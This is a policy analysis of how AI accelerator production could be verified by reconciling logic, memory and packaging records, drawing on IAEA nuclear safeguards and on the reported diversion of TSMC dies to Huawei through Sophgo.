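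Samples can contradict written records because nuclear reactions and radioactive decay leave traces of the material's history. For example, plutonium-241 decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two can show when someone last purified the plutonium. A forger would have to make the isotopes match the written records, which is far harder than changing a number in a ledger.

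The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium North Korea had made. Testing its nuclear waste might have shown that. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared structures that analysts believed to be waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to take samples there. North Korea refused. That April, the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council, which gave the inspectors no additional powers.

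The North Korean case is the clearest evidence in the nuclear record that inspection can work even when a single state controls every account. But the inspectors relied heavily on evidence from outside those accounts. They had physical access to the declared plants, which the United States would almost certainly not have obtained, and satellite photographs that they could not have taken themselves. Discovering the lie did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States, and announced it again in 2003.

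South Africa, by contrast, let inspectors study its old operating records and uranium mining, visit many former weapons sites and interview the managers and scientists who had worked there. The IAEA reported in 1992 that it had no evidence of missing material, and later concluded that South Africa had dismantled its weapons programme. Inspectors were able to reconstruct years of past production, but they had the cooperation of a government that wanted them to succeed.

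### Assessing the state as a whole

After Iraq, the IAEA began to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. Until 1992, states had to give the IAEA a new plant's design only 60 to 90 days before nuclear material arrived, when construction might be almost finished. The IAEA then asked them to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. An unreported plant could then be a violation even while it was being built, as the IAEA later found in Iran and Syria.

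In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states provide more information and admit inspectors to more places, including uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. Inspectors can take environmental samples and examine shipping records, and at a declared site they may need to give only two hours' notice. The protocol applies only to states that agree to it.

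The IAEA now plans inspections for each country as a whole, an approach it calls the State-level concept. Analysts list the technically plausible routes by which the country could obtain material for a bomb. On one route, the country might take used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal in a hidden workshop. Inspectors then choose checks that could detect a step on each route. The analysts deliberately do not consider whether the government wants a bomb.

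The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) commits the IAEA to keeping nuclear material accounting and on-site checks at the core of the system. At that time, 53 countries had inspection plans of this kind. All of them had accepted the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA had already found no sign of secret nuclear activity in any of them, so the method was first used in full in the countries that caused least concern.

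For a country that has accepted the protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use if it has evaluated all its information and found no sign to the contrary. This conclusion is weaker than proof. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that inspectors can sometimes prove a violation but never definitively prove compliance. Because the IAEA is not an intelligence agency, its chance of finding a hidden plant depends greatly on what other governments tell it.

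A similar analysis for chips would list the routes to an undeclared accelerator, such as under-reporting by a packager, a secret packaging plant or a false scrap report, and identify which measurements could reveal each one. Reconciliation between stages would cover some of these routes, and would not need to cover them all if satellite images, equipment sales or informers covered the rest.

### Regional inspectorates

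Both the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspect nuclear plants in the European Union. Through Euratom, which dates from 1957 and has the same members as the EU, the European Commission keeps the accounts for nuclear material in the member states and sends its own inspectors. No single member government therefore controls the accounts that the IAEA checks. A government that wanted to hide plutonium would have to deceive Euratom as well as the IAEA, or persuade Euratom to help.

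The two organisations have shared equipment, data and inspection schedules since 1992 to save money. They therefore risk making the same errors, for example if both rely on one faulty instrument, so the IAEA keeps the ability to reach its own conclusions.

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The two countries had been rivals with nuclear programmes outside full international inspection, so each had a strong interest in finding out whether the other was cheating.

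ABACC creates the opposing interests that a single-state chain lacks. A Brazilian official can order a Brazilian plant to falsify its accounts but cannot give orders to the Argentine inspector who measures the stock. Mutual inspection would fail if the two governments agreed to cover up each other's cheating. Since 1994 the IAEA has also inspected in both countries under an agreement with the two governments and ABACC, and its inspections provide a check on such collusion.

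Two rival countries that both make AI accelerators could in principle inspect each other this way. The arrangement works best when both have chip plants, because each can then withhold access if the other stops cooperating. A country without chip plants could send inspectors to one that has them, but it would not have this leverage.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium. Dies, memory stacks and accelerators are separate objects, and for such items the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for to be exactly zero. Any other result means that someone made a mistake or something is missing. A packaging plant also has scrap and half-finished packages, but an inspector who can see them can count them too.

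A chip inspector can also tolerate larger losses than a nuclear inspector. Eight kilograms of plutonium matter even if they come from a plant that handles a ton, so nuclear inspectors look for losses of less than 1 percent. A few stolen accelerators would hardly affect a country's computing power. The diversion in the earlier example, 10,000 accelerators out of 110,000, is 9 percent of output.

But chips lack the physical evidence that exposed North Korea. Accelerators do not leave particles on a factory wall that reveal how many the factory made, and no known measurement of a declared chip shows whether undeclared chips exist. An inspector who arrives after production has ended must rely on records, surviving scrap and any hidden chips that turn up. A chip inspectorate would therefore need to start counting while the plants were running, and it would know much less about accelerators made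 before it arrived.

Chip designs also change quickly. The properties of plutonium are permanent, so the IAEA can use the same 8 kg threshold for decades. Each new accelerator model, however, can have a different number of dies and memory stacks and a different type of memory. Computing power per chip also rises, so a number of missing accelerators that was unimportant one year might matter a few years later. Inspectors would have to keep revising their calculations and the size of the diversion they were trying to detect.

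Commercial secrets would be a problem, but the IAEA has ways of handling them. At a state's request, it can draw a separate accounting boundary around a sensitive step and measure what goes in and out without studying the process inside. At plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, inspectors make occasional unannounced visits under rules that protect the technology. Similar rules might let chip inspectors count the dies entering a packaging line without seeing how its machines work.

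The greatest difference between nuclear and chip inspections is legal. IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because its government has signed an agreement allowing it. No inspectorate has a comparable right to enter chip plants, and establishing one would require the consent of the same governments that inspectors might suspect. Iraq after 1991 was an exception to the need for consent, because the Security Council imposed inspections on it just after it had lost a war.

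## Industry data: who controls logic, memory and packaging

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI accelerators, owns no chip plants. TSMC makes its logic dies and does much of the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use a TSMC process with twice the transistor density of anything that SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes in volume. The three memory makers earn over 90 percent of global DRAM revenue, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*. That figure covers every type of DRAM, and their lead in HBM is probably larger.

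### Nearer two parties than three

When TSMC packages its own dies, it is both foundry and packager, like the merged company in the earlier example. If an inspector suspects TSMC, the memory makers' count is the only check available.

When another company, such as ASE of Taiwan or Amkor of the United States, packages TSMC's dies, there is again a third party besides TSMC and Nvidia. Nvidia also keeps its own records of what it orders and receives, which help if TSMC is suspected of diverting chips but not if Nvidia is.

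One large memory maker can be enough to cover for a false declaration by TSMC, so having three makers does not give an inspector three checks. Suppose TSMC packages 120,000 accelerators with eight memory stacks each but declares only 100,000. SK Hynix supplied 600,000 of the 960,000 stacks, Samsung 240,000 and Micron 120,000. The false declaration requires a total of 800,000 stacks, so Samsung would have to leave 160,000 out of its records, while SK Hynix and Micron could report truthfully. A diverter can therefore approach whichever large supplier seems most willing, although Samsung would then have to explain why it sold so little of what it made.

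The memory and logic stages also overlap. SK Hynix announced in April 2024 that TSMC would help make the base die, the bottom layer of each of its HBM4 stacks. Each stack has one base die, so TSMC's count of base dies could expose false figures from SK Hynix. But if TSMC is suspected of diversion, it already knows roughly what SK Hynix's records will show.

No single government has authority over both TSMC and the South Korean memory makers. But memory makers also manufacture outside their home countries, so the location of a head office can mislead. Micron is American but makes much of its HBM in Taiwan, so an accelerator with Micron memory may go through all three stages (logic, memory and packaging) there. Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory plants in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, though US rules have kept those plants from modernising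 and both companies are putting their newest memory elsewhere.

### State money, state orders and common owners in China

China's accelerators come from a separate and less transparent set of companies. Huawei designs the leading chips. For an inspector, it matters whether the government only owns shares in these companies or also directs them, and whether Huawei controls its suppliers.

SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor made with an improved version of SMIC's technology (Bloomberg Government, *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950, Huawei's accelerator for 2026, to depend much more on SMIC than the 910C did. SMIC's largest shareholder at the end of 2024 was Datang, a state-owned telecommunications company that held about 14 percent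 of its shares.

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM. Reuters reported in July 2026 that it has backing from Anhui province and the Big Fund, the national government's investment fund for semiconductors. The same fund backs YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage.

CXMT has resisted Huawei despite having state backing. According to Reuters, CXMT raised its prices for months and refused Huawei's demands for relief. In June 2026 it ordered engineers from SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei, to leave its Hefei research centre at once. They had been helping to maintain machines there. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that SiCarrier's executives blamed the expulsion on the price dispute. The companies still do business, but the engineers have not been allowed back.

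If Huawei were hiding accelerators from its own government, CXMT's sales records would be useful evidence because the two companies have quarrelled. The quarrel does not prove that CXMT would refuse to falsify the records, since Huawei could offer it a higher price.

There is also some evidence of state direction. Chinese authorities have asked CXMT and YMTC to put domestic customers first, and two sources told Reuters that state-owned companies face restrictions on buying foreign memory. When CXMT and YMTC raised prices, several Chinese electronics companies complained to the industry ministry, which said in April that it would crack down on hoarding. But by July CXMT was charging more than Samsung for some server memory, so the government evidently does not fully control its chipmakers, at least when obeying would cost them money.

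China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens, including private companies, to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. Nobody has shown that the government has used this power to make companies falsify chip counts for national security reasons, but an inspector could not rule it out just because a company has private shareholders.

A change of shareholder may do little to make a supply-chain stage more independent, as two recent sales show. YMTC's parent company arranged to sell its 39 percent stake in XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026). In 2024 China Resources, a state-owned conglomerate, took control of the packaging company JCET by buying shares from the Big Fund and a subsidiary of the foundry SMIC. The second sale cut a tie between SMIC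 and JCET, which would help an inspector who suspected SMIC. But both buyers were state-backed, so neither sale would help an inspector who suspected the government.

Less is known about packaging than about logic or memory. Wccftech's older article *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026*, citing DIGITIMES, names JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics as Huawei's packaging partners. If they still are, Huawei's accelerators pass through more separate companies than Nvidia's. China's chain would then have more independence between firms than TSMC's but less between governments.

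### The reported network of 11 plants

Several reports claim that Huawei secretly runs many of its own suppliers. If so, a foundry, a memory maker and a designer that look like separate companies might not keep independent records.

The claim dates from 2023, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, told Bloomberg that Huawei had at least two plants and was building at least three more. It said Huawei had registered the plants under other companies' names and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the national government and the city of Shenzhen. Mobile World Live notes that the association's members include TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. These members know the industry well, but some compete with Huawei or its suppliers.

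The plants on that first list made fairly simple products. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* describes an older-generation logic plant run by Pensun (PST), memory plants run by Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure, and a PXW plant for image sensors and radio chips.

In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that it had compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 and found three new plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reports that Huawei runs one of them, SiCarrier runs another and SwaySure runs the third. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* adds that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei-affiliated laboratory with money from Shenzhen's government. Huawei denied any connection with SiCarrier or SwaySure, but the Financial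 Times reported that Huawei was helping them find investors and sharing staff and technology with them.

The figure of 11 plants comes from two South Korean outlets, The Elec and Quasarzone, which cited unnamed industry sources. Tsai and Li relayed the outlets' claim in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that Huawei directly or indirectly controls seven companies with 11 plants. The plants listed do not total 11. One passage lists nine production plants, five belonging to SiEn and two each to PXW and PST. Another lists three for SwaySure, which would bring the total to 12.

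Tsai and Li also report that city agencies own or oversee most of the seven companies. They say that SZMII, a Shenzhen state investment company, owns PXW, PST and SwaySure outright, but they also cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that Huawei had invested in all three alongside SZMII. Both statements can be true only if Huawei has since sold its shares or holds them through someone else.

The claim resurfaced in July 2026 with reports of a new memory plant. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were planning a large DRAM plant in Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* linked this to the 11 plants and noted that Huawei denies the network exists. According to tbreak, the details of the new plant came from a single anonymous account on X, so the articles that repeat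 them are no better evidence than the original post. tbreak also reported that one website that passed the details on put its own confidence at 55 percent.

TechRadar considers the US government's Entity List, a register of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence, the strongest support for the claim. The United States has listed several of these companies for their links to Huawei. The listings show what American officials believe, but officials have published little of their evidence.

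The reports make it likely that Huawei has close ties to SwaySure, PXW, PST and SiCarrier, and that Shenzhen's government paid for much of the construction. They do not establish that there are 11 plants or that Huawei manages them all. An inspector who suspected Huawei should treat these companies as possible accomplices. Who managed the plants would hardly matter to an inspector who suspected the Chinese government.

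The secrecy about ownership also makes it harder for inspectors to know which plants to visit. Kharon, which researches sanctions risks, found suppliers that had not disclosed their links to Huawei. Experts it interviewed suggested that the suppliers might fear US sanctions, or might be shielding Huawei at the government's direction. Inspectors who asked Huawei for a list of its plants and suppliers might get an incomplete one.

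The table summarises who stands behind the main Chinese companies:

| Company | Stage | State owners or backers | Reported link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Logic | Datang, the largest shareholder | Makes its logic dies |
| PXW and PST | Logic | Shenzhen city | Said to be under its control, which Huawei denies |
| CXMT | Memory | Big Fund, Anhui province | Supplier in a dispute over prices |
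| XMC | Memory | State-backed investor in Wuhan | Partner in developing HBM |
| SwaySure | Memory | Shenzhen city | Said to be under its control, which Huawei denies |
| JCET | Packaging | China Resources | Packaging partner |

### Who makes Huawei's HBM

Reconciling supply-chain records requires knowing whose records to compare, and nobody outside Huawei seems to know who makes its newest memory. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 with memory under its own brand names, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the faster 950DT. It has not disclosed where or how this memory is made, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says that Huawei designs the memory in-house but has provided few details about production. In late November, Downing's *The state of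 China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) still described Huawei's HBM as having no named source.

CXMT is the most obvious candidate. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could be the source of the 950PR's memory, which is probably not true HBM, and that CXMT and XMC together supply the HBM for most 950DTs. TrendForce cites a report that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, but it names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, not Huawei, as the customers testing it. Downing says no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate unless the two mean different things by volume.

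SwaySure is another possibility. Asia Business Daily describes it as working on ways to stack HBM, but this work was still at the research stage in 2025. Huawei could also be putting its own name on memory that contains foreign parts.

Huawei is doing serious design work. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company plans to present a custom HBM with a data connection twice as wide as the current standard at a chip conference in February 2027. The design bonds five layers of silicon together as whole wafers, which would require a well-equipped plant, but a design paper does not show who would build the memory.

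Huawei may not buy all the memory for its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, itself. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report in The Information, published by 4 November 2026, that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM because Chinese makers could not produce enough. Huawei reportedly told some customers that the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Both companies say they comply with US export rules, which forbid such sales to China, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

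The report concerns only some customers and an accelerator that does not go on sale until 2027. It rests on anonymous sources, and Huawei has not confirmed it. But if the practice spread, memory stacks would be harder to account for. In the earlier examples, one memory maker delivers stacks to one packaging plant. Here a dozen customers might each bring their own stacks, and the packager could blame any surplus or shortage on one of them. Samsung and SK Hynix would have accurate records of how many stacks they made, but those records would show sales to lawful buyers elsewhere.

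### What China still needs from abroad

Huawei's chain is not yet a pure single-state chain, because some of its machines, materials and components come from outside China.

Chinese chipmakers depend most on foreign suppliers for chipmaking machines. CXMT and YMTC print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says only ASML makes the more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Chinese buyers have been unable to get these since the Dutch government began withholding export licences in 2019. SMIC and Huawei also used US technology to make an advanced phone chip in 2023, according to *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024).

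A chip plant needs many types of machine, and China would have to make all of them to become self-sufficient. MERICS gives the example of etching, which cuts patterns into the wafer. Chinese companies have 11 percent of the market for etching machines, but their machines often cannot replace foreign ones.

Chinese chipmakers' dependence on foreign equipment is shrinking unevenly. YMTC has replaced about half its equipment with Chinese machines since the United States put it on the Entity List in 2022, two people told Reuters. One of SwaySure's plants reportedly uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier. If that is true, foreign suppliers would have no sales records from which to estimate the plant's capacity. But making simple memory with Chinese tools does not show that China could make advanced logic the same way.

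Servicing is harder to assess. Complex foreign machines usually need spare parts and software from their makers, but since October 2022 US rules have barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. SiCarrier's presence at CXMT suggests that Chinese engineers have taken over some of the maintenance, though Reuters does not say whose machines they were working on.

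Materials are another dependence. Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that transfers a circuit pattern to the wafer. Huawei owns part of Shanghai Winscene, a photoresist maker that is building a new factory, according to TrendForce. Huawei also has a stake in Aerotech, which supplies valves and gas pipes to chip plants. These investments suggest that Huawei wants Chinese alternatives, but they don't show how soon it will have them.

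Older stocks of foreign components are running out. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues estimated a stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of its stacks in about a month, between the announcement of US restrictions in December 2024 and the date they took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile in 2026.

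Once that happens, a larger share of Huawei's dies and memory will come from companies under Chinese authority, and the foreign records covering the older components will no longer help. Smuggled or customer-supplied HBM may slow this change. Foreign machines will remain in Chinese plants for years, but a machine's sales record gives only a rough idea of how many chips it could make.

### Samsung and the American plans

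Samsung can make an accelerator without any outside supplier of logic, memory or packaging. It runs a foundry, makes HBM and does advanced packaging, and it sells all three as a single service. In July 2024, for example, it announced an order from the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks that combined Samsung's most advanced logic with its packaging. TSMC still makes the logic for most accelerators, so Samsung makes few of them entirely in-house.

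An inspector who suspected Samsung of hiding such accelerators could get outside records of them only from the customer and from suppliers of materials such as blank wafers. Samsung is therefore a clearer case of vertical integration than Huawei, whose control over its suppliers is disputed. But the South Korean government could order Samsung to open its plants and punish it for lying. In China, only the Chinese government could do this, and the inspector might suspect it too.

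The United States is trying to bring all three stages to its own territory. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, including two advanced packaging plants. Micron announced in June 2025 that it would make more DRAM in the United States and package HBM there. SK Hynix plans to start assembling HBM at a plant in Indiana in 2028.

If these plans succeed, a single accelerator could go through every stage under US government authority. The companies' nationalities would still provide some independence. TSMC would probably keep production data at its headquarters in Taiwan, and the DRAM wafers for SK Hynix's plant would come from South Korea, where the US government cannot alter the wafer count. An accelerator with TSMC logic and Micron memory would have fewer records abroad.

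The proposed Terafab project would go further by putting every stage under one firm and one government, which is the hardest case for reconciliation. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in January 2026 that the company needed a very large American plant for logic, memory and packaging, but the plan is still vague (LaPedus, "Terafab's fuzzy logic", *Foundryecosystem Report*).

### The view from Beijing

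An American inspector would probably regard TSMC and SK Hynix as independent of each other, because Taiwan's government cannot give orders to a South Korean company. A Chinese inspector checking whether the United States had hidden accelerators might not agree.

To Beijing, the companies' home governments appear to act together. The Dutch government restricts ASML's sales to China, and the United States has pressed it to restrict them further. US rules determine what memory the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix may sell to Chinese customers. The Decoder reports that Beijing has brought up these restrictions in trade talks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which accused Huawei of running secret plants, has Taiwanese, South Korean, Dutch and American members. Some Western analysts want more coordination. *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, from the British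 defence research institute RUSI, argues for joint export controls among small groups of supplier countries.

The earlier probability model can show what this distrust would do. Suppose the suspect is TSMC, so that the memory maker is the only other party. An inspector who thinks the memory maker decides for itself, with a 0.2 chance of joining a diversion, is left with a suspicion of 4.8 percent when the records match. Now suppose a Chinese inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an order from Washington covers both companies, and that such an order would succeed with probability 0.9. The memory maker's overall chance of joining is then

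0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

and the suspicion after a match is 0.11 ÷ 0.91, or about 12 percent. The two inspectors have seen identical records.

This may overstate how united the countries are. Refusing to sell is also much easier to coordinate than falsifying production records, because export controls are public and companies that break them can lose access to American technology. A government that wanted records falsified in secret would have to persuade officials and employees in several democracies to risk a scandal for another country's benefit.

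The companies also have conflicting interests. Apple has lobbied the US government not to put CXMT on the Entity List because it wants to buy Chinese memory, while Micron has pressed for tighter restrictions. Four people told Reuters that the Trump administration was divided. Samsung and SK Hynix still have valuable plants in China, so Beijing could punish the companies if it caught them falsifying records. Samsung reportedly rushed to ship 7 million HBM stacks before the US restrictions took effect, which suggests that it complies with US rules but doesn't share the aims behind them.

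## Case reports and estimates: what outsiders have detected in chip supply chains

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found a logic die that TSMC had made. US restrictions had cut Huawei off from TSMC four years earlier. TSMC had counted the dies correctly, but it had sold them to a company other than Huawei.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

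*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Huawei was planning in 2020 to have TSMC make a 7-nanometre AI chip when export controls stopped it. TechSpot, citing two unnamed Reuters sources, reported that Huawei later gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, which passed them to TSMC. In an August 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China dated the orders to 2023 and 2024 and valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024).

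Estimates of the number of dies differ. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei now had all of them. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* cites a Reuters figure of nearly 3 million, which is close to the 2.9 million estimated by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. The committee chairman's letter mentions "millions" of dies, but it cites SemiAnalysis for both this and the $500 million, so it does not independently confirm either figure.

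News of the teardown came out on 22 October 2024 in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2025). After learning what the teardown had found, TSMC informed the US authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, according to *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024). The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

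A year later, TechInsights again found TSMC dies, this time in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that this was the same die as in 2024 and that the company had since stopped making and selling it.

US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. Notebookcheck reported that TSMC had already received a fine of that size, but in August 2026 the committee chairman's letter still described the penalty as potential.

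### What TSMC could see

TSMC knew how many wafers it had made, which process it had used and which company had ordered them, but not necessarily what the dies were for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may forbid a foundry to analyse its customer's design file, and that even a foundry that can read the file may find it hard to work out how powerful the chip is.

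At the time, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal limits on performance. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packaging company to build it into a more powerful chip. The Ascend 910C, which joins two dies, shows how much performance packaging can add.

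TSMC may still have had files from Huawei's planned 2020 chip, and could have compared them with Sophgo's design if its contracts allowed this. It could also have asked to see a finished Sophgo product containing the die. Unlike recounting the wafers, either check would have tested Sophgo's story.

### Samsung's memory

Huawei also needed HBM, which it could buy legally until December 2024. CSIS reports that the US plan to restrict HBM sales to China leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of planned production. Most of it came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies.

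Much of the buying apparently happened just before the controls took effect, when Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million HBM stacks. That was enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would also need 1.75 million logic dies.

Samsung's sales records would have shown this surge and the names of the immediate buyers. Samsung could have asked those buyers which dies the memory was for. But an honest customer stockpiling before a ban would also suddenly buy more, and a shell company could have lied to Samsung as Sophgo apparently lied to TSMC.

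The records are more useful for estimating the most Huawei could produce. With the 13 million foreign stacks that Patel and colleagues estimate, Huawei could make at most about 1.6 million 910Cs. The 2025 teardown found an older type of memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which supports the idea that Huawei was using up a stockpile. This limit no longer holds once Chinese companies make HBM in quantity or smugglers bring in more. In one smuggling route, buyers removed HBM from packages with cheap logic dies, and Samsung would have recorded a sale to a Taiwanese design company.

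### Would comparing the records have exposed Sophgo sooner?

In the summer of 2024, an inspector with access to the records of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could have noticed if Sophgo had bought little or no HBM. The 910C has two dies and eight HBM stacks, or four stacks per die, so Sophgo would have needed 11.6 million stacks to make similar accelerators from 2.9 million dies. But Sophgo could have replied that its product, like many chips, did not use HBM.

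Adding up sales to all Chinese buyers would have been more informative than checking one customer at a time. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC supplied enough dies to use 11.6 million memory stacks, and that foreign memory makers supplied 13 million stacks. Together, these companies' sales records would have indicated well over a million accelerators, even if TSMC's records did not name Huawei.

However, most of that memory arrived too late to help. Without the 7 million stacks from the final rush, Huawei could have had at most 6 million by the time of the teardown. These would have been enough for 1.5 million dies, and the inspector would have had to ask where the dies were coming from.

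The Chinese foundry SMIC would have been a plausible answer. CSIS puts its 7-nanometre output in early 2025 at 20,000 wafers a month, with a yield of about 20 percent. If each wafer had room for 80 large dies, that would be 320,000 good dies a month:

20,000 × 80 × 0.20 = 320,000

SMIC also makes phone processors, but even a tenth of this capacity would have produced 384,000 dies a year. The comparison could therefore have prompted an investigation in 2024, but it would not have identified TSMC or Sophgo.

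A packager's records would have been better evidence, because they would have shown what Sophgo's dies went into. TSMC supplied the dies unpackaged, according to the committee chairman's letter, so someone else had to package them. If the packager was a Chinese company working for Huawei, an American inspector would have had little chance of seeing those records. Examining a finished accelerator avoided this problem, much as the plutonium samples in North Korea gave inspectors evidence that did not come from the government's records.

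### The US rule that followed

BIS issued its foundry due diligence rule on 16 January 2025. Under the rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made with a 14/16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. A foundry can overcome this presumption if a recognised designer or packaging company attests that the chip is below the limits. A foundry that does the packaging can also provide the attestation itself.

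The rule uses two measures that BIS thought companies could verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can check the number of transistors with the packaging company. This check compares supply-chain stages, but it covers the type of chip, not the quantity. Another Sophgo would find it harder to pass off a powerful chip as a weak one, but the check would not reveal, for example, that an approved customer had ordered 110,000 chips and sold 10,000 to Huawei.

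CSIS warns that an approved designer could be tempted to do just that. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin, concludes that the rule and a companion rule closed most of the earlier loopholes, but expresses doubt that BIS can enforce the two rules. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025 to oversee all the technologies it controls.

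The legal status of the foundry rule became unclear in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the companion AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had introduced the worldwide licence requirement, so foundries could have argued that the requirement no longer applied to them. In August 2026, the committee chairman wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to comply, and he asked BIS to resolve the uncertainty.

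BIS has since revised the rules:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | Moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December |
| 19 November | Repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 19 November | Narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers without approved or authorised status |

The November restrictions depend on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In South Korea, 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back a fast route through approved packaging companies. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries.

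The foundry rule is therefore in force in a stricter form. BIS is taking comments on the November changes until January 2027.

### Counting Huawei's accelerators from outside

Analysts have also estimated how many accelerators China makes. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Huawei has made roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024. Analysts can check these figures against the supply of dies.

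Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, Huawei would have had to start 867,000 packages, using 1.73 million dies, to finish 650,000. The table compares this with the low and high estimates of TSMC's deliveries and assumes that a 910B takes one die and that none were lost in packaging:

| Millions of dies | TSMC made 2.0 million | TSMC made 2.9 million |
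|---|---|---|
| Used for 910Cs | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Used for 910Bs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TSMC dies left over | −0.33 | 0.57 |

SMIC must have supplied at least 330,000 dies if the lower estimate is right, but if the higher one is right, Huawei could have made all these accelerators without SMIC and still had more than half a million dies in stock. The estimates therefore don't show whether SMIC contributed any dies. The result would still look reasonable if SMIC had also made several hundred thousand undeclared dies.

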